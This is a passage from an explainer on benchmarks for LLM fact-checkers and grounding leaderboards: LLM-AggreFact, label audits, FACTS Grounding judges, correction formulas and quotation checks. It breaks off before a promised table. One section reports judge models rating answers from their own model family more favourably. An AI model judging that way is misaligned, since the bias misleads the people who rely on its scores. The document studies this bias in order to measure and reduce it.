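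But planted errors can be easier to detect than real ones. Laban and colleagues also tested SummaC, one of the older trained checkers, on 150 summary sentences, most of which had a planted error such as a swapped date, name or pronoun. SummaC's balanced accuracy was 96.8%. On unaltered claims from the benchmark LLM-AggreFact, neither version of SummaC scored above 71.3%, even with a cut-off tuned for each dataset.

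### LLM-AggreFact

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact as a collection of ten existing datasets with 12,949 test claims. Language models or other programs wrote the claims in every dataset except Wice.

| Dataset | Claims | Test items | Average document length (words) | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 558 | 563 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 370 | 49% |
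| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 922 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 915 | 19% |
| Wice | Wikipedia sentences with cited pages | 358 | 1,683 | 69% |
| Reveal | Steps in a model's reasoning | 1,710 | 103 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 1,841 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from chatbot answers | 1,566 | 100 | 76% |
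| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts in 32 fields | 3,702 | 506 | 20% |
| LFQA | Long answers to "explain like I'm five" questions | 1,911 | 380 | 41% |

Several of these datasets had a label for partial support, which LLM-AggreFact counts as unsupported. The benchmark excludes datasets with planted errors. It also excludes the *FActScore* biographies, because the people who labelled them may have consulted different articles from the ones a checker would receive.

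A checker's score is the average of its balanced accuracy on each dataset, so the 358 claims in Wice count as much as the 3,702 in ExpertQA. AggreFact-CNN has fewer than 60 unsupported summaries, so catching one more of them raises a checker's score on that dataset by almost a point.

Checkers must use the same cut-off on every dataset, because someone with a new kind of document usually has no labelled examples to tune the cut-off with. Without tuning, some checkers' scores fall far more than others. One version of SummaC drops from 71.3% to 62.1%, while MiniCheck-FT5 drops only from 75.1% to 74.7%.

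The public leaderboard has since added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset. When LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* announced the leaderboard, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck ranked first, ahead of much larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Decision models have since overtaken MiniCheck, and nimble-v4-max led with 79.5% in November 2026.

### Tests that require the exact faulty words

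A correct verdict on a whole sentence doesn't show that the checker found the actual error. When Laban and colleagues read the explanations of 16 early language models, only three had explained the error correctly more than half the time. In a *span-level* test, annotators mark the words that the source does not support, and the checker has to mark the same words.

RAGTruth, one of the main datasets of this kind, has a test set of 2,700 texts written by language models, each with the evidence the model received. The texts include summaries, answers to questions and descriptions based on structured data. Only about 3% to 4% of their words are marked as faulty. FaithBench has 750 summaries, written by ten models from the same 75 passages. Its annotators also sorted the faulty words into "unwanted", "benign" and "questionable".

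*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines these two datasets with four others into a test of 6,461 examples. Checkers receive an F1 score based on individual words, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the checker's marked words that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' marked words that the checker found.

This measure can penalise a checker that has found the error. In an example from *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a summary mentions "a record number of sales", but the source doesn't say the sales were a record. If the annotator marks only "record" and the checker marks "record number of sales", recall is 1 but precision is 1/4, so F1 is 0.4.

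The table shows some of Huang and Lane's results on summaries. Both trained detectors learned from RAGTruth's training data.

| Detector | RAGTruth | FaithBench | Summaries by older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 |

The trained Llama model scored highest across the benchmark's six kinds of task, with 0.518 against GPT-5-mini's 0.498. But two of the six come entirely from RAGTruth, and on the other four GPT-5-mini averages 0.464 and the Llama model 0.397. The overall ranking therefore mostly reflects how similar the tasks are to the Llama model's training data.

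GPT-5-mini marked at least one word in 7,542 of the 10,066 passages labelled faulty and missed the other 2,524. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the missed passages by cause, and it attributed 64% of them to labelling errors. If that is right, about 16% of the passages labelled faulty in the benchmark should not have been. However, no person checked GPT-5.4's sorting, and as a related model it may make the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini.

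Annotators made some of the labels in *SHAM-Bench* without seeing the documents that the checkers are given, the same problem that kept the *FActScore* biographies out of LLM-AggreFact. Three of the benchmark's datasets came without suitable documents, so Huang and Lane had GPT-5 find some. A checker that judges a claim correctly by these documents can therefore disagree with the label.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues avoid having to decide where a faulty passage begins and ends. In their benchmark of 1,405 news summaries, the checker writes a sentence describing each error, and another model compares these descriptions with the annotators'. In one summary, two Apollo 11 astronauts are both 39 and land on the Moon on 16 July 1969. The checker should report that Armstrong was 38 and that 16 July was the launch date.

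The best of four models, all now at least two years old, reached an F1 of 0.67. The models often reported omissions from the summary as errors, although the prompt told them to check only what it contained. They also tended to accept details that were true but absent from the source. Asking for a yes-or-no verdict first made the results worse, because the models then passed too many faulty summaries before looking for individual errors.

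### An audit of 1,749 labels

The leaderboard's announcement describes its datasets as high quality and labelled by experts. Seo and colleagues tested how far such labels can be trusted. They sampled claims from the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact and from SciFact, Hover and CoverBench. After removing the claims that a model judged impossible to check on their own, they had 1,749, about half of them labelled as supported. Reading every document carefully would have taken too long, so they used disagreement between models and labels to decide which claims to review:

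1. Four models judged every claim: o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. For about 40% of the claims, at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini checked the written reasoning behind these verdicts. It asked whether the reasoning covered the whole claim, led logically to the verdict and made only justified inferences. The reasoning passed all three checks for 344 claims.
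3. Two of the paper's authors read each of these claims with its document and the model's reasoning. They recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

The original label counted as wrong if both readers found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable. This happened for 117 claims, 6.7% of the full sample. In 68 cases, both found the model clearly wrong. The remaining 159 (9.1%) counted as ambiguous. The readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the claims, so they rechecked disagreements that might have been slips and corrected some of their answers.

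In one of the 68 cases where the model was wrong, the document was a data file from a malaria vaccine trial. Five of the 14 vaccinated volunteers and all six in the placebo group became infected. The claim was that the infection rates differed by 0.643, which is correct (1 − 5/14). The model counted only 13 vaccinated volunteers, calculated 0.615 and rejected the claim, yet its reasoning passed all three checks.

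Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous claims into four main kinds, with 2.5% left over.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document has only the surname "Richardson", and the claim names Terry Richardson. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A company said its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the claim is that it apologised. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The document lists the phonetic symbol ɲ, and the claim calls it the Spanish ñ. |
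| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the claim is "around 198 pounds". |

The "Red Devils" claim mentioned earlier, from AggreFact-CNN, fits two of these kinds. A reader has to recognise the nickname and also work out from the context that "United" means Manchester United. Seo and colleagues classified it under knowledge and only later noticed the second problem. But few readers would dispute the weight example, so some of the 159 claims may have a clear answer after all.

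The ambiguous claims became a separate set, GrayFacts. ClearFacts contains the other 1,590 claims, including 117 with corrected labels. Removing the ambiguous claims and correcting the labels changed the ranking of the checkers.

| Checker | Macro F1 before cleaning | Macro F1 on ClearFacts | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1, 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2, 5 |
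| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3, 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4, 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5, 4 |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, but it finished only 0.5 and 1.7 points behind the two open reasoning models, and differences that small could be due to chance. Its change relative to o1, from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 points behind, is more convincing.

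Scores on GrayFacts are much harder to interpret. The general models without examples in their prompts scored between 7.5 and 26.7 against the original labels, far below chance. Seo and colleagues suggest that the source datasets follow different rules for ambiguous cases. But the way the claims were selected would produce low scores on its own, because every claim in GrayFacts is one on which at least one strong model disagreed with the label.

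### Did the models bias the audit?

The audit could change a label only if a model had disagreed with it, so every correction moved the labels closer to some model's verdict. A checker that tends to agree with the four models used to select labels for review would gain from this even if it were no better than MiniCheck.

Seo and colleagues' main safeguard was to leave those four models out of the ranking. Human readers also made the final decision on each of the 344 claims the models had picked out. These precautions help, but they don't remove the problem. OpenAI made both o1, which rose in the ranking, and o3-mini, which helped select the claims. The readers also saw the model's reasoning before they decided, which may have swayed them. Their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help but warned them not to trust it fully.

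Nobody reviewed the other 1,405 labels, so any mistake that all four models shared with the annotators is still there. A good test would be to have people label a random sample of these claims without seeing any model's reasoning. The 117 errors show that bad labels are common enough to matter, but the new ranking is less certain until someone runs that test.

As Seo and colleagues point out, the total of 16% mislabelled or ambiguous claims also does not apply to the original datasets, because they had already removed many hard-to-check claims and balanced the labels. In samples of 100 claims per dataset, their deliberately strict filter rejected 6 from Reveal, 63 from ExpertQA and 85 from RAGTruth. The full benchmark still contains all of these claims.

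### Audits that found the opposite mistake

Most of Seo and colleagues' corrections changed a label from "unsupported" to "supported". In their sample from AggreFact-CNN, the number of unsupported summaries fell from 47 to 21, and the number of supported ones rose from 47 to 62.

Two other audits found many errors that annotators had missed. In 2023, Laban and colleagues examined cases in AggreFact where GPT-4 disagreed with the label. They found that more than 7% of the samples were mislabelled because the annotators had overlooked an inconsistency. Peisakhovsky and colleagues started with 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent with their sources. They asked a model to list as many possible errors as it could, then reviewed its suggestions by hand. In 128 of the 500 summaries, at least one suggested error was real. They discarded summaries when they could not settle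 whether a suggestion was right, and 284 of the 500 remained in the benchmark as consistent.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because each audit was more likely to find one kind of mistake than the other. A model told to find every possible error will mostly find missed errors. Seo and colleagues' audit used a more lenient prompt that let models accept a claim if the document strongly implied it, and half the labels they judged were "unsupported", so they would mostly find labels that were too strict. Either kind of audit alone probably underestimates the total number of wrong labels.

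Wrong labels also make good checkers look more alike. Suppose a share e of the labels in a pass-or-fail test is wrong, and the checker's own errors are unrelated to the label errors. A checker with true accuracy a then gets a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term covers the cases where the checker and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. If e is 6.7%, a perfect checker scores 93.3% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84.6%, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.7.

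Ambiguous claims further lower the score that a perfect reader could get. If it also matched the labels of only half the ambiguous claims, it would score about 89% on Seo and colleagues' original sample. At the same rates on LLM-AggreFact, bad labels would account for about half of the gap between the leader's 79.5% and a perfect score, though this is a rough estimate because the two sets of claims differ. People also disagree about labels. When three of *MiniCheck*'s authors independently labelled 80 of its training examples, each matched the labels they later agreed on only about 85% to 88% of the time, on average.

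Huang and Lane expect annotation quality to have little effect on the ranking of methods in *SHAM-Bench*, because it combines many datasets. But Seo and colleagues' sample combined even more datasets, and its ranking still changed.

### What reasoning the datasets require

Even with perfect labels, a benchmark would measure only the skills that its claims require. For *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 claims from LLM-AggreFact. They kept the 24,100 cases where its verdict matched the label. After reading 1,000 of these by hand, they described six kinds of reasoning:

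- matching the claim to a passage that directly supports or contradicts it
- working out what the document implies
- noticing that the document lacks the necessary information
- combining information from several places
- noticing that the claim is broader or narrower than the source
- checking a sequence of steps.

Direct matching was by far the most common. Checking a sequence of steps was rare, appearing in about 0.9% of cases in RAGTruth, where it was most frequent. The datasets otherwise differed widely. About half the cases in AggreFact-CNN required combining information. Fewer than 1% of its cases involved noticing that information was missing, compared with over 70% in FactCheck-GPT.

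Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that high scores mainly reflect an ability to find and match the right passage. The datasets may be somewhat more demanding than that, because the study left out the roughly 21% of claims on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label. Some of those claims were presumably mislabeled, but others probably needed the most difficult reasoning. The model's written reasoning may also differ from how it actually reached its answers.

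They also trained a small checker, ClaimTrace, on this reasoning and sorted its errors into five types. It sometimes accepted claims because they shared words with the source (*lexical overlap*), failed to combine evidence (*insufficient aggregation*), or misread a negation or a time. At other times it required explicit evidence for every detail (*overcautiousness*) or made up a justification. For mathematical claims, they added arithmetic errors as a sixth type.

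| Claims | Most common error | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | Lexical overlap, 5.3% of all claims | Insufficient aggregation, 4.6% of all claims |
| SciFact | Overcautiousness, 41.4% of errors | Negation or time, 32.8% of errors |
| Mathematical problems | Arithmetic, 43.2% of errors | Overcautiousness, 25.0% of errors |

Reducing lexical-overlap errors to improve ClaimTrace's LLM-AggreFact score might therefore help very little on scientific claims. But ClaimTrace has only a billion parameters, and a larger model would probably make different errors.

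The paper opens with an example in which MiniCheck rejects the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gives the temperature as 212°F. Rao and Callison-Burch treat this as a reasoning failure. But converting the units requires knowledge that isn't in the document, so Seo and colleagues might have classed the claim as ambiguous.

### What a score predicts about a new kind of document

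A large difference between two checkers' average scores on LLM-AggreFact is likely to hold for similar text, but a small one isn't. In *MiniCheck*'s comparison, MiniCheck-FT5 averaged 13.3 points more than a model of the same design trained only on general entailment data, and it scored higher on all ten datasets. GPT-4 averaged only 0.6 points more than MiniCheck-FT5, scoring higher on six datasets and lower on four. Its largest lead was 8.2 points, on Wice, and its largest deficit was 7.0 points, on ClaimVerify, which tests citations from AI search engines. MiniCheck-FT5 would therefore have been the better choice for checking those citations, despite its lower average.

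The average is also a poor estimate of how many errors a checker will make. GPT-4's average of 75.3% includes 87.8% on Reveal and 59.2% on ExpertQA. The result on the most similar dataset is a better guide, unless the developers trained the checker on that dataset. For a detector trained on RAGTruth, a high RAGTruth score predicts little about its performance on FaithBench, although both datasets contain news-length summaries by language models.

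There may be no dataset similar to a long contract or a set of laboratory reports. The documents in LLM-AggreFact average between 100 and about 1,800 words, and its claims rarely depend on passages that are far apart. A high score on it is therefore weak evidence that a checker will find an exception 40 pages after the clause it limits. The score also depends on the annotators' standards. A checker that agrees with the annotators about whether to accept a full name or a rounded number may still be too strict or lenient for a lawyer or an editor.

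## Using model checkers to score other models

Developers also use checkers to compare writer models. They give each model the same documents and requests, have a checker judge the answers, and publish the share that pass. An editor who doubts a single flag can check it against the source, but someone reading a leaderboard sees only an overall score, which includes the checker's mistakes.

### FACTS Grounding

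FACTS Grounding is Google DeepMind's test of whether models keep to a document they are given. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 860 public examples and 859 private ones. Each consists of a document, a request written by a person, and an instruction to use only the document. One example pairs a document about federal marijuana prosecutions with the request "What did the first circuit conclude?" Documents can be up to 32,000 tokens, but the average is only 2,500, so the scores mostly reflect performance on fairly short texts. The requests also avoid mathematics, complex reasoning and expert knowledge.

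Scoring works as follows:

1. The writer model answers the request.
2. Several *judges*, the benchmark's name for its checkers, decide whether the answer addresses the request. Suppose the request is to explain why a company's revenue fell, and the model answers that the company faced challenges. The financial report supports this answer, but it tells the user nothing. Without this step, a model could raise its score by saying very little.
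3. Each judge then decides whether the document supports every claim in the answer that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer.
4. A judge's score for the model is the share of answers it passes, and the final score is the average over the judges. Answers that failed step 2 count as failures.

The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, and an answer failed step 2 only if all three rejected it. Step 2 lowered final scores by 1 to 5 points. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same examples for the second version but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Kaggle, a data-science platform that is also part of Google, holds the private examples and runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

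The table shows some of the results from December 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

| Writer model | Grounding score, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (also a judge) | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 (also a judge) | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

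Most of these scores have a margin of error of about two points, so second, third and fourth place are effectively a tie.

A single bad claim fails a whole answer on the grounding test, so a model's score can be much lower than the share of its claims that are supported. If every answer had ten claims and errors were independent, a model with about 96% of its claims supported would score 69%. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* therefore reads too much into the percentages when it concludes that the best model "gets facts wrong roughly one-third of the time". It bases this on Gemini 3 Pro's average of 68.8% over this test and three others, on web search, memory and images.

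The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with human ratings of 320 answers, and the rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Rater | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers rejected | All answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 17% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 27% | 64.1% |
| Human raters | – | – | 78.8% |

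Together, the two judges would score these answers at 70.3%, about eight points too low. Both were also right less often than a program that passed every answer, which can easily happen when most answers are sound. Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by macro F1, where they scored higher than every other model and prompt in the comparison.

Changing the judges can greatly change a model's score. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects published results, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, apparently under the first version's judges. The model scored 69.9% on the same examples with the new judges. The two figures may come from slightly different releases of the model, but the change of judges probably explains most of the 15-point drop. Scores from the two versions should therefore not go into the same chart.

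Vectara runs a narrower leaderboard that covers only summaries. Models summarise a set of documents, and Vectara's own checker estimates how often the summaries contain something the source document does not support. The company sells tools for answering questions from documents and for detecting unsupported statements, so the leaderboard also advertises its products. That doesn't make the results wrong, but because one checker does all the scoring, readers can't spot its consistent errors by comparing its scores with another checker's. They would want to see its error rates on each model's summaries, measured by someone other than Vectara.

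### From a flag rate to an error rate

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 5% were wrong, but the checker flagged 13.5% because it caught 80% of the wrong claims and also flagged 10% of the sound ones. A leaderboard that used the flag rate as the writer model's error rate would make that error rate look almost three times as high as it is.

If we know how often the checker errs, we can work backwards by rearranging the earlier formula for the flag rate. With q as the flag rate, and c and f again as the shares of wrong and sound claims that the checker flags, the true error rate is

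w = (q − f) / (c − f)

In the example, this gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5%.

A checker also shrinks the real difference between two models' error rates, multiplying it by the denominator, c − f. With c − f = 0.7, if a writer model's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, its flag rate falls only from 13.5% to 11.4%. The two FACTS judges shrink differences far more. On average, they catch 58% of ungrounded answers and reject 22% of grounded ones, so a real gap of 10 points between two models would appear as about 3.6 points.

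The correction depends on accurate estimates of c and f. If the false-alarm rate in the example were 12% instead of 10%, the same 13.5% flag rate would mean that 2.2% of the claims were wrong. If it were 8%, 7.6% of the claims would be wrong. Estimating a 10% false-alarm rate to within two points takes about 860 hand-labelled sound claims. Someone with that many labels for each writer model might reasonably skip the checker and compare the models on the labels.

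### When the checker's errors depend on the writer

Suppose two writer models each get 5% of their claims wrong, and the checker catches 80% of the wrong claims from both. But it also flags 5% of the first model's correct claims and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second model paraphrases more.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 15% |
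| Flag rate | 8.75% | 18.25% |
| Corrected with the average false-alarm rate, 10% | below zero | 11.8% |
| Corrected with its own false-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |

The second model looks more than twice as bad, although the two are equally reliable. Applying the same correction to both makes the comparison worse, because the first model then appears to make no errors. Only a correction that uses separate error rates for each model gives the right answer.

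In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) show that real checkers behave this way. They ran five checkers on the validation half of LLM-AggreFact, where most of the datasets contain text from several writer models. The table shows the shares of unsupported claims in the part of RAGTruth where models answered questions from supplied passages.

| Writer model | Human labels | Flagged by MiniCheck 7B | Flagged by GPT-4 Turbo |
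|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.4% | 23.9% | 23.4% |

MiniCheck's false-alarm rate is at most about 4% for GPT-4, since it flagged 4.3% of that model's claims. For Llama 2 70B, the rate is at least 23%, even if MiniCheck caught every labelled error. As a result, a real difference of 3 points between the two models' error rates became 22 points in MiniCheck's results. MiniCheck also flagged Llama 2 70B's claims more often than Mistral's, although Mistral made over twice as many errors. Some of these "false alarms" may be real errors that the annotators missed, and Godbole and Jia acknowledge that they took the labels as accurate.

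The FACTS results may show the same problem. If the judges catch 58% of ungrounded answers, even a model whose answers were all ungrounded would fail only 58% of the time, but o4-mini failed 70.7% of the time. Some of those failures may be answers that did not address the request. The judges probably also caught a larger share of o4-mini's ungrounded answers than of those in the human-rated sample, perhaps because o4-mini's contained several errors each. The 58% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 68 ungrounded answers.

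Godbole and Jia found two tendencies that could make a checker favor some writer models over others. First, all five checkers relied heavily on shared wording. They often rejected supported claims that used few of the source's phrases, and on summaries and long answers they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source, so a leaderboard built on such a checker would reward copying. Second, a checker may reject supported claims when it reads a long document in pieces. MiniCheck 7B passed 84% of the supported claims about long documents in Wice, but only 63% when it had to read 500 words at a time. This would lower the scores of writer models that combine facts from distant pages.

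### Similar accuracy, different scores

Two checkers can be about equally accurate and still give a writer model very different scores. On TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of interview summaries, all five checkers had balanced accuracies between 66% and 72%. According to the human labels, about 19% to 20% of each writer model's claims were unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated this share for all six writer models, by 7 to 13 points, and a small version of MiniCheck overestimated it for all six, by 11 to 15 points. For one writer model, the share of unsupported claims was 19.2% according to the human labels, 6.3% according to GPT-4 Turbo and 31.4% according to the small MiniCheck.

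The errors grow when a single unsupported claim fails the whole text, as in FACTS Grounding. An unsupported claim appeared in 49% of the same writer model's summaries, but GPT-4 Turbo estimated 19% and the small MiniCheck model estimated 79%. A reader who saw only GPT-4 Turbo's estimate would think the writer model usually keeps to its source, while one who saw only MiniCheck's would think it almost unusable.

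In the paper's ranking results, GPT-4 Turbo ordered an average of 26% of pairs incorrectly, and MiniCheck 7B 20%, on the eight datasets with at least six writer models. In each of these errors, the checker either found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that they did show. Neither checker ever reversed a significant difference, though the small MiniCheck did so once. The rankings held up well where the writer models differed widely. On LFQA, a set of long answers in which the rate of unsupported claims ran from 7% to 79%, MiniCheck 7B got all 15 pairs right. A large gap on a leaderboard therefore usually points in the right direction, while a small one may come only from the checker's errors.

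### Testing the correction

Godbole and Jia also tested whether the correction formula helps, using MiniCheck 7B on the four parts of RAGTruth. In each part, they calculated c and f from one writer model's labelled claims and used them to correct the flag rates of the other five models. They repeated this with each writer model in turn. The table shows how far the estimated error rates were from the true ones on average, in percentage points.

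| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Formula | Adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers from passages | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four parts. Much of the error came from the choice of labelled claims. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote so few unsupported claims in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries (0.8%) that they gave almost no basis for estimating how many the checker catches. With its labels, the estimates for the other models were off by 66 points on average. With labels from Mistral 7B, where 13.5% of the claims were unsupported, the average error was only 1.8 points, compared with 4.2 without any correction. Godbole and Jia therefore advise against using the best writer model as the source of labelled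 claims. But on the descriptions of businesses, Mistral's labels didn't help either.

Moving the checker's cut-off worked better. With the cut-off set so that the checker flagged the same share of the labelled claims as people did, its false alarms and missed errors cancelled out, and the estimates improved on all four parts. This method doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate, and it requires a checker that returns a score, not just a label. Choosing the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy, as many developers would do by habit, gave worse estimates than leaving the cut-off unchanged.

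### Two checkers on Reddit's AI answers

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Claire and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audits Reddit Answers, an AI search feature that writes answers from users' comments and links to some of them. The paper is mostly about which comments the feature picks, but it also tests whether the comments support the answers, using claims that nobody had labelled.

They split answers into single claims and sampled 2,000 claims. For each one, they assembled three sets of evidence: the comments quoted in the answer, the comments listed as sources but not quoted, and the eight most similar unused comments from the same discussions. Two checkers, MiniCheck 7B and GPT-4o-mini, judged every claim against each set. A claim counted as unsupported if none of the three sets supported it.

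| | Share of the 2,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Unsupported according to MiniCheck | 28.8% |
| Unsupported according to GPT-4o-mini | 11.0% |
| Unsupported according to both | 8.7% |
| Unsupported according to at least one | 31.1% |

The share of claims by Reddit's AI that appeared unsupported depended on the checker: more than a quarter with MiniCheck, but about one in nine with GPT-4o-mini. MiniCheck flagged 79% of the claims that GPT-4o-mini flagged, while GPT-4o-mini flagged only 30% of those that MiniCheck flagged. Agreement between the two was moderate for quoted comments (kappa of 0.42) and close to chance for comments that the answer had not used (0.09).

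Goyal and colleagues sensibly treat neither figure as the true rate and call the 8.7% a conservative signal. The true rate could still fall outside the range of 8.7% to 31.1%, because both checkers may reject the same accurate paraphrase or miss the same dropped qualifier.

Correcting the 28.8% figure with error rates from an earlier test would be unreliable, because the result depends heavily on which dataset the rates come from. On LFQA, Godbole and Jia found that MiniCheck 7B caught 78.6% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 8.2% of supported ones. With those rates, the correction formula turns 28.8% into 29.3%. On ExpertQA, MiniCheck caught 66.8% and wrongly flagged 46.8%, which gives a negative error rate. Both datasets consist of long answers to people's questions, much like Reddit Answers. Labelling a few hundred of the Reddit claims by hand would give a better estimate than any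 correction taken from another dataset.

The comparison between topics may be more reliable than the totals. Answers about personal finance had the highest rate of unsupported claims according to both checkers (37.5% and 13.5%). But financial claims may be harder to check, which could raise both figures even if the answers are no worse than those on other topics.

### Do judges prefer their own model family?

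If a judge is more lenient towards text from its own model or its maker's other models, its errors favour one company. Jacovi and colleagues report that the judges in the first version of FACTS Grounding rated their own answers higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average. But a model's own answers might really be better, so it helps to check how a judge from a third company rated the same answers.

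The next table does this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, before answers that did not address the request were removed. Each figure is Claude's score minus GPT-4o's.

| Judge | Claude's lead, public examples | Claude's lead, private examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 points | −2.1 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.5 points | 4.8 points |

Gemini, which was not itself being scored in this comparison, gave Claude and GPT-4o almost equal scores. Claude scored itself well above GPT-4o, while GPT-4o scored itself slightly above Claude. Claude also rated the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku more favourably against GPT-4o than either of the other judges did, which suggests that its preference extends to other Claude models.

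Gemini showed no such preference when it judged its own answers against GPT-4o's. It put itself ahead by 3.5 points on the public examples and 1.8 on the private ones, while Claude put Gemini ahead by 4.4 and 6.1. GPT-4o's preference for itself was too weak to put it first, and it ranked two of Google's models first and second on both sets of examples. Across the three judges and two sets, a Google model came first in five of the six rankings. The exception was Claude's ranking of the public examples, where it put itself first.

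Differences in judges' strictness matter more here than their preference for models from their own family. On the public examples, Gemini passed 88.4% of Claude's answers, while GPT-4o passed 72.7%. A strict judge distorts the ranking little if it is equally strict with every model, but the published percentage then depends heavily on which judges are on the panel.

Averaging scores from several judges reduces the effect of a judge favoring its own company's models, but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges gives its own model five extra points, the model's final score rises by 1.7 points, and with two judges it rises by 2.5. The second version of FACTS Grounding has only two judges, from Google and OpenAI, so models from Anthropic and xAI can't benefit in this way. The top four models in December 2025 all came from the two companies with a judge, but so did the bottom two, o3 and o4-mini,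 so this preference cannot explain most of the ranking.

Cheng and colleagues also checked for this bias in their test of memory, where models answer short factual questions without a document. A panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 ranked the models in the same order as Gemini alone, so the team kept Gemini as the only judge. This is reassuring for short answers with a known correct response, but a judge of long answers has to decide what counts as a fair paraphrase, which leaves more room for it to favour writing like its own.

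## Practices that make a check more reliable

When a model cites a whole guideline or contract, the reader has to find the sentence that supports the claim. If the model must quote that sentence word for word, a program can immediately confirm that it appears in the document, and whoever judges the claim can read a few lines rather than the whole document.

### Exact quotations

*Verifiable by Construction* tested how well this works in medicine. Fourteen models from six companies answered 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini had written the questions from the guidelines, so the answers were in there somewhere. Every model received the same guideline sections for a given question and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short exact quotation after each claim. The answers then went through four stages:

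1. A program splits the answer into sentences, and a model picks out those that make a clinical claim.
2. A program checks whether a citation follows each claim.
3. A program looks for the quotation in the cited section. It ignores differences in capitals, spacing, dashes and footnote marks, and it allows an ellipsis if the fragments appear in their original order.
4. DeepSeek V4 Flash, acting as the checker, reads the question, the claim and the matching quotations. It decides whether the quotations support every point of the claim, some points or none, or contradict it. The majority of three verdicts counts.

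| Writer model | Claims | With a matching quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

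Using a program to match quotations against the source is most useful with weaker models. About three in ten of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations did not match the guideline. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched, but they fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

The next table sorts the claims that had a matching quotation but were not fully supported. The last column adds up the published counts.

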